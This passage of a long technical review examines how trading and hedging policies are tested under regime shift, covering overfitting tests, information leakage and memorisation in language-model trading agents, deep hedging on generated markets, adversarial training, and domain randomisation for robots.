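| PPO, combinatorial | 8.0% | Accepted | −35.0% |
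| TD3, combinatorial | 9.6% | Accepted | −59.1% |
| PPO, walk-forward | 17.5% | Rejected | −49.4% |
| SAC, combinatorial | 21.3% | Rejected | −59.5% |

Buying equal amounts of all ten currencies lost 47.8%. Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents did better, and they recommend the PPO agent that lost 35%. Their results offer little support for the general claim. Two of the three accepted agents lost more than both the rejected walk-forward agent and the equal-weight portfolio. The accepted agents lost 50% on average and the rejected ones 54%, which is a small difference for five agents in one two-month test.

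The test also used information that nobody could have had in April. All the agents followed a rule to sell everything when an index of market volatility passed about 90, and Gort and colleagues set that level from the index's average during the two crashes in the test period.

Still, this comes closer to a regime-shift test than most backtests do, because the agents trained on three months of prices and were then tested on a crash. The overfitting test measured only whether good settings stayed good within those three months, so a low score did not show that the agents would perform well in the crash.

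### Tests for research that never stops

The deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of overfitting both assume that the developer analyses a finished record. In practice, developers check results every day, drop weak rules, add new ones, and may stop as soon as something looks good. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) offers a test, called Promote, that remains valid under this kind of monitoring.

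Each new rule starts with an evidence score of 1, and only returns after its registration count. Every day, the computer converts the rule's return after costs into a number Y between −1 and 1 and updates the score:

new score = old score × (1 + λY)

The number λ sets how strongly each day counts. The full method averages over five values of λ chosen in advance. If a rule has no edge, its score is not expected to grow, and Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of the score *ever* reaching 480 is at most 1 in 480. With 24 such rules, the chance that any of them ever reaches 480 is therefore at most 24/480, or 5%. This holds however often the developer checks the scores, and even if the rules resemble one another. Developers can also add rules later if they reserve part of the 5% for them.

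In the trading example with λ = 0.2, a winning day multiplies the score by 1.2 and a losing day by 0.8. At p = 0.6, the score typically takes a little over 300 days to reach 480.

Benhamou and colleagues compared Promote with the common habit of checking repeatedly for significance at the 5% level. They randomly flipped the signs of real returns to build 3,000 artificial histories with no profitable rule. Repeated checking approved at least one of 24 rules in 94.5% of the histories, while Promote approved none. In a second simulation, an agent kept proposing whichever candidates had done best so far. Repeated checking led to a false approval in 93% of runs, compared with 1.8% for Promote.

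The drawback is that Promote takes years to approve a rule that works. In simulations where one rule had a real advantage of 14.4% a year before costs, Promote approved it 70% of the time, typically after about nine years. It approved a rule with an advantage of 9.6% in only 8% of simulations. On real prices from 2015 to 2026, it approved none of 24 calendar rules, such as trading on Mondays or at the end of the month, and the highest evidence score among them was 1.93.

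Nine years is long enough for the regime to change before the test ends. Promote also gives no warning of a later change, as Benhamou and colleagues state. If p fell to 0.4 just after the evidence score for the rule that bets on repetition reached 480, the score would typically be back to 1 about 100 days later. By then, the developer would already have approved the rule. Benhamou and colleagues suggest letting approvals expire and requiring each rule to pass again on fresh data. Each renewal uses part of the same 5%, so later renewals need stronger evidence.

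### Information from the future

Language-model traders read prices and news and decide what to buy and sell, and several have reportedly made large profits in backtests. These results are especially vulnerable to *information leakage*, in which a policy benefits from information a real trader would not have had at the time.

A backtest can overstate returns by trading on news before it was published. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by date and traded at that day's closing price, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But companies often publish results after the market closes. When the backtest used each headline's real publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

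The choice of shares can also leak future information into a backtest. Wang's benchmark uses 56 of today's largest American companies. Holding equal amounts of them in 2020 would have earned 40%, compared with 17% for SPY, partly because a company that is large today has usually done well since 2020. This form of *survivorship bias* inflates the results of any policy that trades those shares, so the fair comparison is with holding the same shares.

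Wang checks for leaks by replaying an agent's recorded decisions on a copy of the market data in which everything after a cut-off day is random. If anything the agent saw before that day changes, the software has leaked future data. The choice of cut-off day mattered because the agents traded only every fifth day. The check missed every one-day leak he planted in the 2026 data when the cut-offs were at fixed points in the record, but it caught all 48 planted leaks across the three periods when they were on trading days. The check cannot detect what a language model has already learned in training.

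### Memory that looks like skill

A language model trained on text up to October 2023 may have learned that Nvidia's shares soared that year. If a backtest simulates January 2023 and prompts the model to decide whether to buy Nvidia, the model can give a profitable answer without analysing anything. This can happen even if the developer split the price records perfectly, because the model's training text covers the test period. The advantage disappears for dates after the training cutoff, when that text ends.

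Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, looked for this effect in five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o. They compared the agents' performance in six months of 2021, well before the model's October 2023 cutoff, with their performance in the second half of 2024. The market rose about 13% in both periods. After the cutoff, the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their total returns 50% to 72% lower.

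The researchers also asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about past prices and market events. Average scores ranged from 85% on questions about prices to 93% on questions about how shares reacted to events. When the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators shown to the five agents, between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

The drop in returns is weaker evidence than it looks. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, and all five agents used the same model and traded in the same market. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that market conditions also differ in a later period, so a decline after the cutoff does not by itself prove that memory was the cause. An agent might also leave its predictions unchanged because it uses its inputs poorly, whether or not it remembers the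 outcome.

An experiment in *Profit Mirage* isolates the effect better, because it compares the same models before and after training on the data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on market data from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on the first half of 2022, which was in the training data, rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data outside the training set, accuracy fell by 22% and 18% of its earlier value.

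Remembering the past does not always lead to better trades, however. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data. The correlation between its ranking and the real one was 0.69, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training cutoff. But when Wang gave it market data and asked for forecasts, adding the companies' names did not improve the forecasts. Trading agents that saw real names and dates differed from those that saw aliases mainly in holding more shares. Memory can therefore inflate a backtest, but how much depends on the agent and the task.

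### Language-model traders under stricter tests

Even without the question of memory, the early evidence was weak. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the agent FinMem was originally tested on five stocks over six months, and TradingAgents on three stocks over three months. FinMem's reported gain on Tesla was 62%, but when Li, Kim and colleagues reran it over the same six months, it gained 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Some difference was likely, because earlier studies had left out details such as exact trading costs. FinMem still beat holding Tesla, which lost 20%, but with both models it did worse than holding Microsoft.

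Extending the tests to two decades and more than 100 shares, including companies that had since left the market, markedly shrank the advantages reported earlier. The agents were too cautious when markets rose and took heavy losses when markets fell. Most of those years came before the models' training cutoffs, so memory should, if anything, have helped. The poor results suggest that much of the original success came from testing on a few shares over a short period.

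Wang's benchmark removes the timing leaks and covers three market periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the decline of 2022, and a rise in 2026. It splits each return into *exposure*, which comes from holding shares in general or a broad type such as growth companies, and *alpha*, the remainder, which is attributed to skill in choosing shares. In 91 runs of six models, no alpha was statistically significant, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The agents' trades did about as well as trades in random shares from the same sector, and hiding the headlines from the agents did not measurably change their returns.

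The agents also coped badly with a sudden change. On average, they held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at the low point in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after much of the recovery. In 2022 every model lost less than SPY on average, but only because the agents kept so much of their money in cash. A backtest limited to 2022 could have made that caution look like skill.

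These results do not rule out an edge for some language models. The alpha of a single run has a standard error of about 7% a year, so Wang could have missed a moderate edge in any one run. The average over all runs is stronger evidence against a widespread edge. The agents made one decision a week about very large companies, using public information, so the benchmark does not cover agents with private data or faster access to news.

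Gencay's search for strategies produced a similar result with a second model, Claude Sonnet 5. The best of the model's 80 valid strategies had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 in the selection years and −0.33 afterwards. In five shorter searches, GPT-4.1 found strategies that made money in the held-out years, with ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. None passed the deflated test, and four years is too short to distinguish ratios of that size from luck.

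Few published studies give enough detail to rule out these problems. Xu and colleagues examined 18 papers on language-model trading, chosen to cover the main designs. None fully documented when its information became available, what the model might remember, how it chose shares, trading costs, or how the researchers selected the final version. None applied the deflated Sharpe ratio or the probability of overfitting. Xu and colleagues write that four papers reported separate results for at least two market periods, but they mark six in their table. These omissions do not prove that the reported profits were false, but the missing details can change results substantially. In one reproduction of TradingAgents cited in the review, trading costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

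Testing only after the training cutoff avoids the memory problem but leaves very little history. Gencay calculates that it takes about eleven years of new data to distinguish the profit of a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 from luck. GPT-5.6 Luna has a cutoff of February 2026, so Wang's test period, which ended in November 2026, contained about nine months of new data, in a mostly rising market. Testing the model on a crash means using earlier years, whose prices it may have memorized. Researchers can avoid this by using models trained only on text from before a chosen date, or generated markets, whose prices cannot be in any model's training data.

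## Historical replay: hedging and trading policies trained on generated markets

A historical record contains few separate price paths, while a generator can produce as many as a developer wants. Most studies of policies trained on generated prices concern *hedging*, which means trading to limit the losses from a financial contract. A hedging policy does not have to forecast whether prices will rise or fall, so its success depends less on finding an apparent advantage that may be luck. It still depends on how much prices move and in what pattern, and a regime change can alter both.

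### Hedging an option

A *call option* gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the *strike*, on a fixed date. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 110 or 90 on that date. A bank that sells a call on it with a strike of 100 will owe the buyer 10 if the price rises and nothing if it falls.

The bank can protect itself by buying half a share. If the price rises, the bank loses 10 on the option and gains 5 on the half share. If the price falls, it loses 5 on the half share and nothing on the option. The bank loses 5 either way, so charging the buyer 5 covers the loss exactly.

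Over many days, the bank must keep adjusting its holding. It needs more shares as the price rises, because the buyer becomes more likely to use the option, and fewer as the price falls. The standard rule, *delta hedging*, comes from the Black–Scholes model of 1973, which assumes that trading is continuous and free and that volatility never changes. If volatility rises and the share in the example moves by 20 instead of 10, the bank loses 10 whether the price rises or falls, and the 5 it charged covers only half of that loss.

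*Deep hedging*, which Hans Buehler and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the formula with a neural network. Each day the network takes inputs such as the share price and the time left, and outputs the number of shares to hold. At the end of each price path, the computer adds up the option payout, the trading gains and the trading costs. Training then adjusts the network to reduce some measure of risk. A common one is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss in the worst 5% or 10% of outcomes.

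Five years of daily prices contain only about 60 non-overlapping 20-day paths, so the worst 5% is just three paths. Developers therefore fit a generator to those prices and train the policy on tens of thousands of generated paths, although these still carry the errors of the original sample.

### The compatibility gap

Developers usually judge a market generator by its realism, meaning how closely the statistics of its prices match those of real prices. *Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism* (Hashimoto, Ozaki and colleagues, 2026) argues that a generator used for hedging should instead preserve the risk of the policies the developer is choosing between.

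Let ρ_P(h) be the risk of policy h in the real market and ρ_Q(h) its risk in the generated one. The *compatibility gap* is the largest difference between the two for any policy in the class H that the developer is considering:

Γ = max over h in H of |ρ_P(h) − ρ_Q(h)|

A short proof shows that this gap limits how much performance a policy can lose by training on generated prices. Here ĥ is the trained policy, h_Q is the best policy in the generated market, and h_P is the best policy in the real market.

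1. The trained policy's real risk is at most Γ above its risk in the generated market: ρ_P(ĥ) ≤ ρ_Q(ĥ) + Γ.
2. Training is imperfect, so the policy's risk in the generated market is above the lowest possible there. The difference is the *learning error*: ρ_Q(ĥ) = ρ_Q(h_Q) + learning error.
3. No policy has a lower risk than h_Q in the generated market, so ρ_Q(h_Q) ≤ ρ_Q(h_P).
4. The risk of h_P in the generated market is at most Γ above its real risk: ρ_Q(h_P) ≤ ρ_P(h_P) + Γ.

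Putting these together gives

ρ_P(ĥ) − ρ_P(h_P) ≤ learning error + 2Γ

The bound includes the gap twice because the generator can misjudge both policies, as when it ranks two policies in the wrong order. Unlike the simulation lemma, the bound does not require the generator to get the probability of every price movement right, because errors that leave hedging risk unchanged do not add to the gap.

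Simple generators may have an advantage in learning error. A crude market may have a larger gap than a realistic one, but if the network learns to hedge much more accurately in the crude market, the trained policy can still do better in the real market.

Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that matching a fixed list of statistics does not guarantee a small compatibility gap. Suppose one market always rises by 1 and then falls back, and another always falls by 1 and then recovers. Both have the same mix of daily moves, the same volatility and the same final price. But a *lookback* call pays according to the highest price reached, so one with a strike equal to the starting price pays 1 in the first market and nothing in the second. A bank that sold this call without hedging would lose 1 in the first market and nothing in the second, so the gap is at least 1 if the policies considered include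 not hedging.

### Twelve hedging tasks in a simulated market

To test whether the gap matters in practice, Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the "real" market with the *Heston model*, in which volatility varies randomly around a long-run average. Their generator was *geometric Brownian motion*, the simplest standard model, which keeps volatility constant. They kept both markets the same and changed only the task, so the generator's realism stayed constant. The 12 tasks combined two types of option (an ordinary call and a lookback call), three strikes and two levels of trading cost.

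They trained 50 policies per task in each market on 10,000 paths and tested them on 100,000 new paths from the Heston market. The table shows median results for the six tasks with the lower trading cost, given a starting share price of 100. Extra risk is the increase in CVaR over the best policy trained in the Heston market.

| Option | Strike | Compatibility gap | Extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call | 98 | 0.40 | 0.018 |
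| Ordinary call | 100 | 0.51 | 0.038 |
| Ordinary call | 102 | 0.42 | 0.008 |
| Lookback call | 98 | 0.62 | 0.135 |
| Lookback call | 100 | 0.62 | 0.136 |
| Lookback call | 102 | 0.52 | 0.070 |

Tasks with a larger gap generally had more extra risk, even though the generator was equally realistic in all of them. The median learning error was at most 0.01 in every task, so learning error accounts for little of the extra risk on lookback calls. Raising the trading cost changed the results much less than changing the option did, so the 12 tasks are closer to six separate comparisons.

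The extra risk was only 1% to 12% of 2Γ. The bound is so loose partly because the gap includes errors that don't change the ranking of policies. Calculating the gap also requires the real market's probabilities, which nobody has outside an experiment like this. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore present the gap as a theoretical concept and leave finding a usable substitute to future work.

### Four generators and the Nikkei index

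In a second experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues hedged options on the Nikkei 225, Japan's main share index. They fitted four generators to data from 2018 to 2022: geometric Brownian motion, the Merton model (which adds sudden jumps), the Heston model, and a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to produce new return sequences. The autoencoder also trained on 23 other series, including foreign share indices and currencies. The test used real Nikkei prices from January 2023 to February 2026.

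The learned generator was more realistic than geometric Brownian motion on all eight measures, such as how often extreme returns occur and how long volatile periods last. The table shows their ranks among the four generators, averaged over three measures of risk, where 1 is best. Each entry gives geometric Brownian motion first and the learned generator second. The linear policy multiplies each input by a fixed weight. The band policy trades only when its holding is outside a range that a network chooses, and the free network picks the holding directly.

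| Task | Linear policy | Band policy | Free network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary call, low cost | 1.33 / 3.50 | 2.00 / 1.00 | 2.00 / 4.00 |
| Ordinary call, high cost | 1.67 / 1.33 | 4.00 / 1.67 | 4.00 / 1.00 |
| Lookback call, low cost | 1.00 / 3.00 | 3.00 / 1.00 | 4.00 / 2.00 |
| Lookback call, high cost | 2.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 3.50 | 4.00 / 1.00 |

The learned generator did better in eight of 12 settings and worse in four. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that realism does not reliably predict hedging performance. This is fair, but realism still had some value. The learned generator ranked first in six settings, compared with the three expected by chance, and its average rank was 2.0, compared with 2.5 for geometric Brownian motion. The realism measures compared each generator with prices from the test period, which a developer choosing a generator in 2022 could not have seen.

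The choice of generator could matter a great deal. For the linear policy on an ordinary call with low costs, average losses in the worst 5% of cases were 35% higher after training on the learned generator than after training on geometric Brownian motion. For the band policy on an ordinary call with high costs, they were 25% lower after training on the learned generator.

Learning error may explain some of the simple model's success. The band policy's risk was higher on fresh generated paths than on its training paths, by about 8% with geometric Brownian motion, 18% with the learned generator and 24% with the Merton model. However, the experiment could not separate learning error from the compatibility gap.

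The larger problem is that the test contains little history. Its 771 trading days provide about 38 separate 20-day paths, so the worst 5% consists of roughly two paths, and a single bad month could reverse a ranking. Hashimoto and colleagues repeated the training 50 times, but the repeats measure only how much the result depends on the random seed, and they report no significance tests. The test period came after the data used for fitting, but they do not identify a regime change within the test period, so the experiment is best read as a transfer test.

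### From one volatility model to American index options

Holding shares protects a bank against movements in the share price, but not against a rise in volatility, which makes the option it sold more valuable. The bank can offset this by also buying a second option, whose value rises with volatility too. Traders call the combination *delta-vega hedging*. Options cost much more to trade than shares, so a policy has to balance the added protection against the cost of trading.

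In *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi trained a policy with PPO to make this decision. They first tested it within its training regime, on paths from the same Heston model that generated the training paths. With no trading costs, the best possible hedge is known, and the policy learned to follow it closely. With low costs, the policy scored slightly worse than the delta-vega formula on a combination of average profit and variance, at −0.26 compared with −0.23. When trading the second option cost 5% of its price, the policy did better, at −0.51 compared with −0.87, because the formula kept trading as if trades were free.

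For the test on real data, they fitted the Heston model separately to option prices on each of 251 trading days in 2018 and generated 360,000 training paths from the resulting settings. The policy received only what a trader could observe, such as prices, holdings and time to expiry, and not the simulator's hidden volatility, so they could apply it to real prices without estimating anything further.

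They then ran the policy on S&P 500 index options from January 2019 to July 2022. The table shows the standard deviation of total profit and loss over 60-day periods, as a percentage of the index level. Lower values mean better hedging.

| Year | Delta hedge | Delta-vega hedge | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 2020 | 2.18 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 2021 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
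| 2022 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| All years | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The trained policy had the steadiest results overall, at about the same trading cost as the delta-vega formula. But this advantage came mostly from 2020, when the pandemic caused a crash. In 2021 and 2022, its results varied more than the formula's. Colombi and colleagues calculate that, excluding 2020, the formula reduced the delta hedge's standard deviation by 28% and the trained policy reduced it by 19%.

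The policy also carried over a bias from its simulator. On real data it held more of the second option than the formula did, an average of 0.77 units compared with 0.70, and fewer shares. It had done almost exactly the same in simulation. In the Heston model, bursts of volatility fade, so they affect the value of short-dated options more than long-dated ones, and it takes more of the longer-dated option to offset the one sold. The policy learned to hedge this way in the simulator and did the same in a real market, where volatility may not have behaved as the model assumes.

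This bias may have helped in 2020, because a bank that holds extra options profits when volatility jumps. The policy held 20% more than the formula that year, its largest excess. It might do worse in a regime where volatility fell sharply, or where long-dated options reacted as strongly as short-dated ones. The study cannot show whether the policy was a better hedge or had a bias that happened to suit the crash.

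The 2020 results come close to a regime-shift test, because all the data behind the simulator came from 2018. However, the policy had already trained on some paths with high volatility. These started at an annual volatility of about 32%, which could then rise further, while the index's volatility averaged 29% in 2020. The evidence is also limited because many of the 1,193 test episodes cover the same dates. Only 15 of the 60-day periods are independent, and four of these are in 2020.

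### Training on real prices instead

Colombi and colleagues did not train a policy on real prices, so their experiment cannot show whether generated prices were the better choice. Oskari Mikkilä and Juho Kanniainen made that comparison in *Empirical Deep Hedging* (2023). Colombi and colleagues call it the most systematic study of its kind so far and report that the policy trained on real S&P 500 data did better than the one trained on simulated data.

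That study used intraday prices, which provide many more training examples than daily closing prices. Real data may therefore be the better choice when there is enough of it, although recording prices more often does not add regimes. A developer with only daily prices may still need a generator.

Policies trained on real data still depend on the regime. Colombi and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in which Zernikov trained hedging policies on one year of daily S&P 500 data and tested them on the next, using data from 2015 to 2023. The results did not hold up consistently from year to year.

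Colombi and colleagues give two reasons for preferring simulation despite the 2023 result. A simulator can produce regimes that the historical record lacks, and developers can check the policy in a market they fully understand before using it with real money. The first reason holds only if the developer includes such regimes and the model represents them well enough.

### Randomised and adversarial price paths

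One way to include more regimes in the training data is to vary the generator's settings, a form of domain randomisation. *Robust Deep Hedging* (Lütkebohmert, Schmidt and Sester, 2022) applies this to price paths. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) compares it with a method that searches for the price paths on which the current policy does worst.

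Their *adversarial training* repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy on a set of generated price paths.
2. Calculate how its loss would change if each price were slightly higher or lower.
3. Move the prices in the directions that increase the loss, up to a set limit on the overall change. Paths where small changes do the most harm can receive larger changes.
4. Update the policy using both the original and the altered paths.

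In a simulated Heston market, changes that hardly affected the paths' statistics raised the loss of an ordinary deep hedging policy by 11%, from 1.93 to 2.15.

In tests on unaltered paths, adversarial training helped most when the policy had few training paths. With 5,000 paths, the average loss was 2.86 after adversarial training and 6.21 after ordinary training. With 100,000, both losses were about 1.95. The pattern was similar when He and colleagues changed the market's settings by up to 10%. This suggests that most of the benefit in simulation came from reducing overfitting to a small sample, which is a problem even when the regime stays the same. A developer who can easily generate more paths could get much of the same benefit by training on them.

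The test on real prices is more relevant to a regime change. It covers five large American companies and starts on 9 March 2020, just before the worst of the pandemic crash. He and colleagues trained every policy on 100,000 generated paths. The "fixed" generator used one set of parameters, estimated from the previous 250 days. The "randomised" generator drew its parameters from the range of 26 estimates covering September 2008 to March 2020, following Lütkebohmert and colleagues. The table shows each policy's profit or loss, with share prices scaled to start at 10.

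| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire Hathaway | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed | −2.26 | −0.98 | −2.09 | −1.28 | −4.34 |
| Ordinary, randomised | −0.83 | −0.85 | −0.28 | 0.03 | −0.22 |
| Adversarial, fixed | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.13 | −0.46 | −0.56 |
| Adversarial, randomised | −0.74 | −0.86 | −0.29 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

Both methods reduced the loss for all five companies. The average loss fell from 2.19 to 0.43 with randomisation, to 0.40 with adversarial training, and to 0.37 with both. Combining them added little, and for two companies it gave slightly worse results than randomisation alone.

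The randomised generator's data went back to the 2008 financial crisis, so its policies had trained on conditions estimated from an earlier crash, and some of the benefit may come from the older data. The fixed generator's data had nothing from 2008 and included only the first weeks of the 2020 market fall. Adversarial training on that generator still did about as well, which is better evidence that adversarial training can prepare a policy for a regime that the record barely covers.

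The main weakness of this test is that it has only one price path for each of the five companies, and all five paths cover the same crash. A single profit or loss is also a poor measure of a hedge, because a bad hedge can make money by luck. The improvement over ordinary training on the fixed generator was large and consistent, but these results are not enough to rank the other three methods.

### A market that drifts away from its training data

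Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, studied a market whose regime changes gradually. Their method, WRAP, alters price paths much as He and colleagues did, but it also changes how much each path counts in training. For a path whose loss differs from the average, the new weight is

new weight = old weight × [1 + α × (loss − average loss)]

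With α = 0.1, a path whose loss is 5 above the average counts 1.5 times as much as before. A limit on the overall change in the weights determines α. Altering the paths prepares the policy for price movements slightly different from those in the training data, while reweighting prepares it for more frequent bad periods.

The researchers simulated eight successive blocks of Heston price paths, with the average return and long-run volatility changing steadily from block to block. They trained policies on the first five blocks, used the sixth to choose settings such as how far to alter the paths, and tested on the last two. The table shows the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

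| Training | Sixth block | Seventh block | Eighth block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.87 | 7.95 | 8.99 |
| Reweighting only | 6.32 | 7.24 | 8.13 |
| Altered paths only | 6.25 | 7.05 | 7.81 |
| Both | 6.01 | 6.64 | 7.27 |
| Both, with recent paths counting more | 5.95 | 6.60 | 7.22 |

Using both changes reduced risk in the last block by 19% compared with ordinary training, and average profit was almost unchanged. Giving more weight to recent paths in otherwise ordinary training reduced that risk by only 3%.

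This is a clear test of regime shift, because the data that trained the policies did not include the conditions in the last two blocks. The test is favourable, however, because the sixth block lay partway between the training and test conditions, and the developer could use it to judge how much protection the policy would need. A sudden shift would not provide such a block. Even here, every method lost more as the market drifted, and the best method's risk rose by 21% between the sixth block and the eighth.

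Schneider and colleagues' second experiment, which they describe as using market data, also tests on simulated paths. They fitted models to the prices of the same five companies in 2008–2019, 2020–2023 and 2024–2025, and used paths generated by these models for training, choosing settings and testing. WRAP had lower risk than ordinary training in six of ten comparisons, the same risk in three and higher risk in one. Simulated paths get around having only one real path per company, but the test cannot include price behaviour that the fitted model leaves out, and a real regime change might bring such behaviour.

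The test paths were also based on calmer years than the training paths, which had larger price falls. The experiment therefore mainly shows that protection against bad markets cost little in a better one, and leaves open how the policy would handle a crash worse than any in its training data.

### Training a trading policy against an adversary

Trading policies face a harder version of the problem than hedging policies because their profit depends on the direction of prices. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to generate the difficult conditions. The network takes recent market data and 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates, and produces a new stretch of prices and trading volumes.

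Two policies, a trader and an adversary, then train against each other. The adversary changes the economic indicators that go into the generator, within limits, to reduce the trader's profit. The trader does not observe these changes and has to infer market conditions from prices. For example, if the trader does badly when interest rates rise, the adversary might learn to produce more markets with rising rates.

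Xia and colleagues tested the method on nine funds that track share indices, commodities and currencies. They used data up to 2017 for training, 2018–2020 for choosing settings and 2021–2024 for testing. The table shows their results averaged across the nine funds. *Maximum drawdown* is the largest fall in the policy's value from a peak.

| Method | Annual return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
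| Buy and hold | −0.2% | 36% |
| DQN, a standard algorithm | 9.7% | 25% |
| Full method without the generator; adversary disturbs the trader's inputs | 8.9% | 21% |
| Full method with random changes to the indicators instead of an adversary | 12.0% | 23% |
| Full method | 16.5% | 18% |

The comparison with random changes is the most informative, because both policies trained with the same generator. The adversary produced higher returns than random changes for all nine funds. For one fund, the printed results with random changes are identical to those of an unrelated method, which may be a copying error, but the pattern holds without that fund. The full method also did much better than the version without the generator, which suggests that disturbing the economy behind the prices was more useful than adding noise to the trader's inputs.

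The paper presents the method as robust in extreme events such as the COVID pandemic, but the crash of March 2020 falls in the years used to choose settings. The test years did include 2022, when interest rates rose rapidly and American inflation reached its highest level in about 40 years. None of these funds had existed that long, so the training data had no close precedent, and in that respect the experiment tests the method under a regime shift.

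Nine funds over the same four years still provide limited evidence. Several tend to move together, and a Sharpe ratio measured over four years has a standard error of about 0.5. For most funds, the full method's Sharpe ratio differed from its closest rival's by less than that. Xia and colleagues report a statistically significant overall advantage, but a test that compares results fund by fund treats the funds as more independent than they are.

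The adversary is also limited to markets that the generator can produce. If shares and bonds moved in opposite directions throughout the training data, raising interest rates in the generator would tend to reproduce that pattern. A regime in which they fell together would require a different relation between the economy and prices, which changing the indicators might not produce.

### Results by kind of test

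The evidence is strongest for markets the researchers controlled and weakest for real changes of regime. Most of these studies compare one way of generating prices with another, or a trained policy with a formula. The exception is Mikkilä and Kanniainen's study, which compared training on generated data with training on real data and found that real data worked better. The table groups the studies by the kind of test they ran.

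| Kind of test | Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-regime | Colombi and colleagues, simulated market | Trained policy and delta-vega formula | Policy slightly worse at low trading costs, better at high ones |
| Within-regime | He and colleagues, simulated market | Adversarial and ordinary training | Much better with 5,000 paths, about equal with 100,000 |
| Transfer, between two simulated markets | Hashimoto and colleagues, 12 tasks | Training in the wrong market and in the right one | More risk after training in the wrong market, by an amount that depended on the task |
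| Transfer, to later real prices | Hashimoto and colleagues, Nikkei | Learned generator and simplest generator | Learned generator better in 8 of 12 settings |
| Transfer, to real prices | Mikkilä and Kanniainen | Simulated and real training data | Real data better |
| Transfer, to later real prices | Colombi and colleagues, 2019, 2021 and 2022 | Trained policy and delta-vega formula | Policy steadier in 2019, less steady in 2021 and 2022 |
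| Regime shift, real crash | Colombi and colleagues, 2020 | Trained policy and delta-vega formula | Policy steadier, possibly helped by a bias from its simulator |
| Regime shift, real crash | He and colleagues, March 2020 | Randomised or adversarial training and ordinary training | Both better for all five companies, with one price path each |
| Regime shift, simulated drift | Schneider and colleagues | WRAP and ordinary training | 19% less risk in the last block |
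| Regime shift, simulated from fitted models | Schneider and colleagues, five companies | WRAP and ordinary training | Better in 6 of 10 comparisons, equal in 3, worse in 1 |
| Regime shift, real inflation and rate rises | Xia and colleagues | Adversarial and random changes to the economy | Adversarial changes better for all nine funds |

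## Transfer trials: policies trained in simulation and run on robots and vehicles

The market crash of March 2020 happened only once, which limits how researchers can test a hedging policy on it, but they can repeat a robot task as often as they have time to reset it. A physical trial also exposes a policy to differences from the training simulator that nobody chose, which a test simulator written by the same researchers cannot do. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) lists slack gears, worn parts, bending materials and moving fluids among the effects that simulators of the time left out.

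### Randomising what the camera sees

Tobin and colleagues wanted a robot to find an object on a table using one ordinary camera. They trained a neural network entirely on simulated pictures, and made each picture as follows:

1. Place the target on the table at random, with up to ten other objects.
2. Give every surface a random colour, gradient or checked pattern.
3. Vary the number, position and brightness of the lights.
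4. Move the camera within a box measuring 10 by 5 by 10 cm around its approximate real position, and tilt it by up to about 6 degrees.
5. Record the target's true position as the correct answer.

The simulated pictures looked nothing like a real room. But a network that has seen the tabletop in thousands of colours cannot rely on its colour, so the real tabletop is one more variation. The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. The table shows the error on real photographs, in centimetres, when the researchers left out one kind of variation.

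| Training | Target alone | With other objects | Target partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Camera always in the same place | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No other objects on the table | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

When the training scenes varied in colour and lighting but contained only the target object, the network still located a lone target well on the real table. Its error quadrupled when other objects cluttered the table.

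A robot then used the network's estimates to pick up the target in 38 of 40 trials. The network only located the object, and standard motion-planning software moved the arm, so the trials are evidence that learned perception can transfer, but they did not test a learned policy.

### Choosing the ranges

For a control policy, developers randomise physical settings such as friction and weight. Chen and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which developers build a simulator close to the real machine, calibrate it against measurements, and vary the settings around the calibrated values. As in the trading example, a policy trained on ranges that are too narrow may be no better prepared than one trained without randomisation. If the ranges are too wide, the policy has to learn to control many different machines, including some very difficult ones, and training slows down.

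OpenAI's researchers automated the choice in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their method, *automatic domain randomisation*, widens each range as the policy improves:

1. Start with one simulated hand and set everything to its calibrated value, so that every range has zero width.
2. Pick one setting, such as the size of the object, and fix it at one end of its current range. Draw the other settings at random from theirs.
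3. Run the policy, and repeat until there are enough results for that end of the range.
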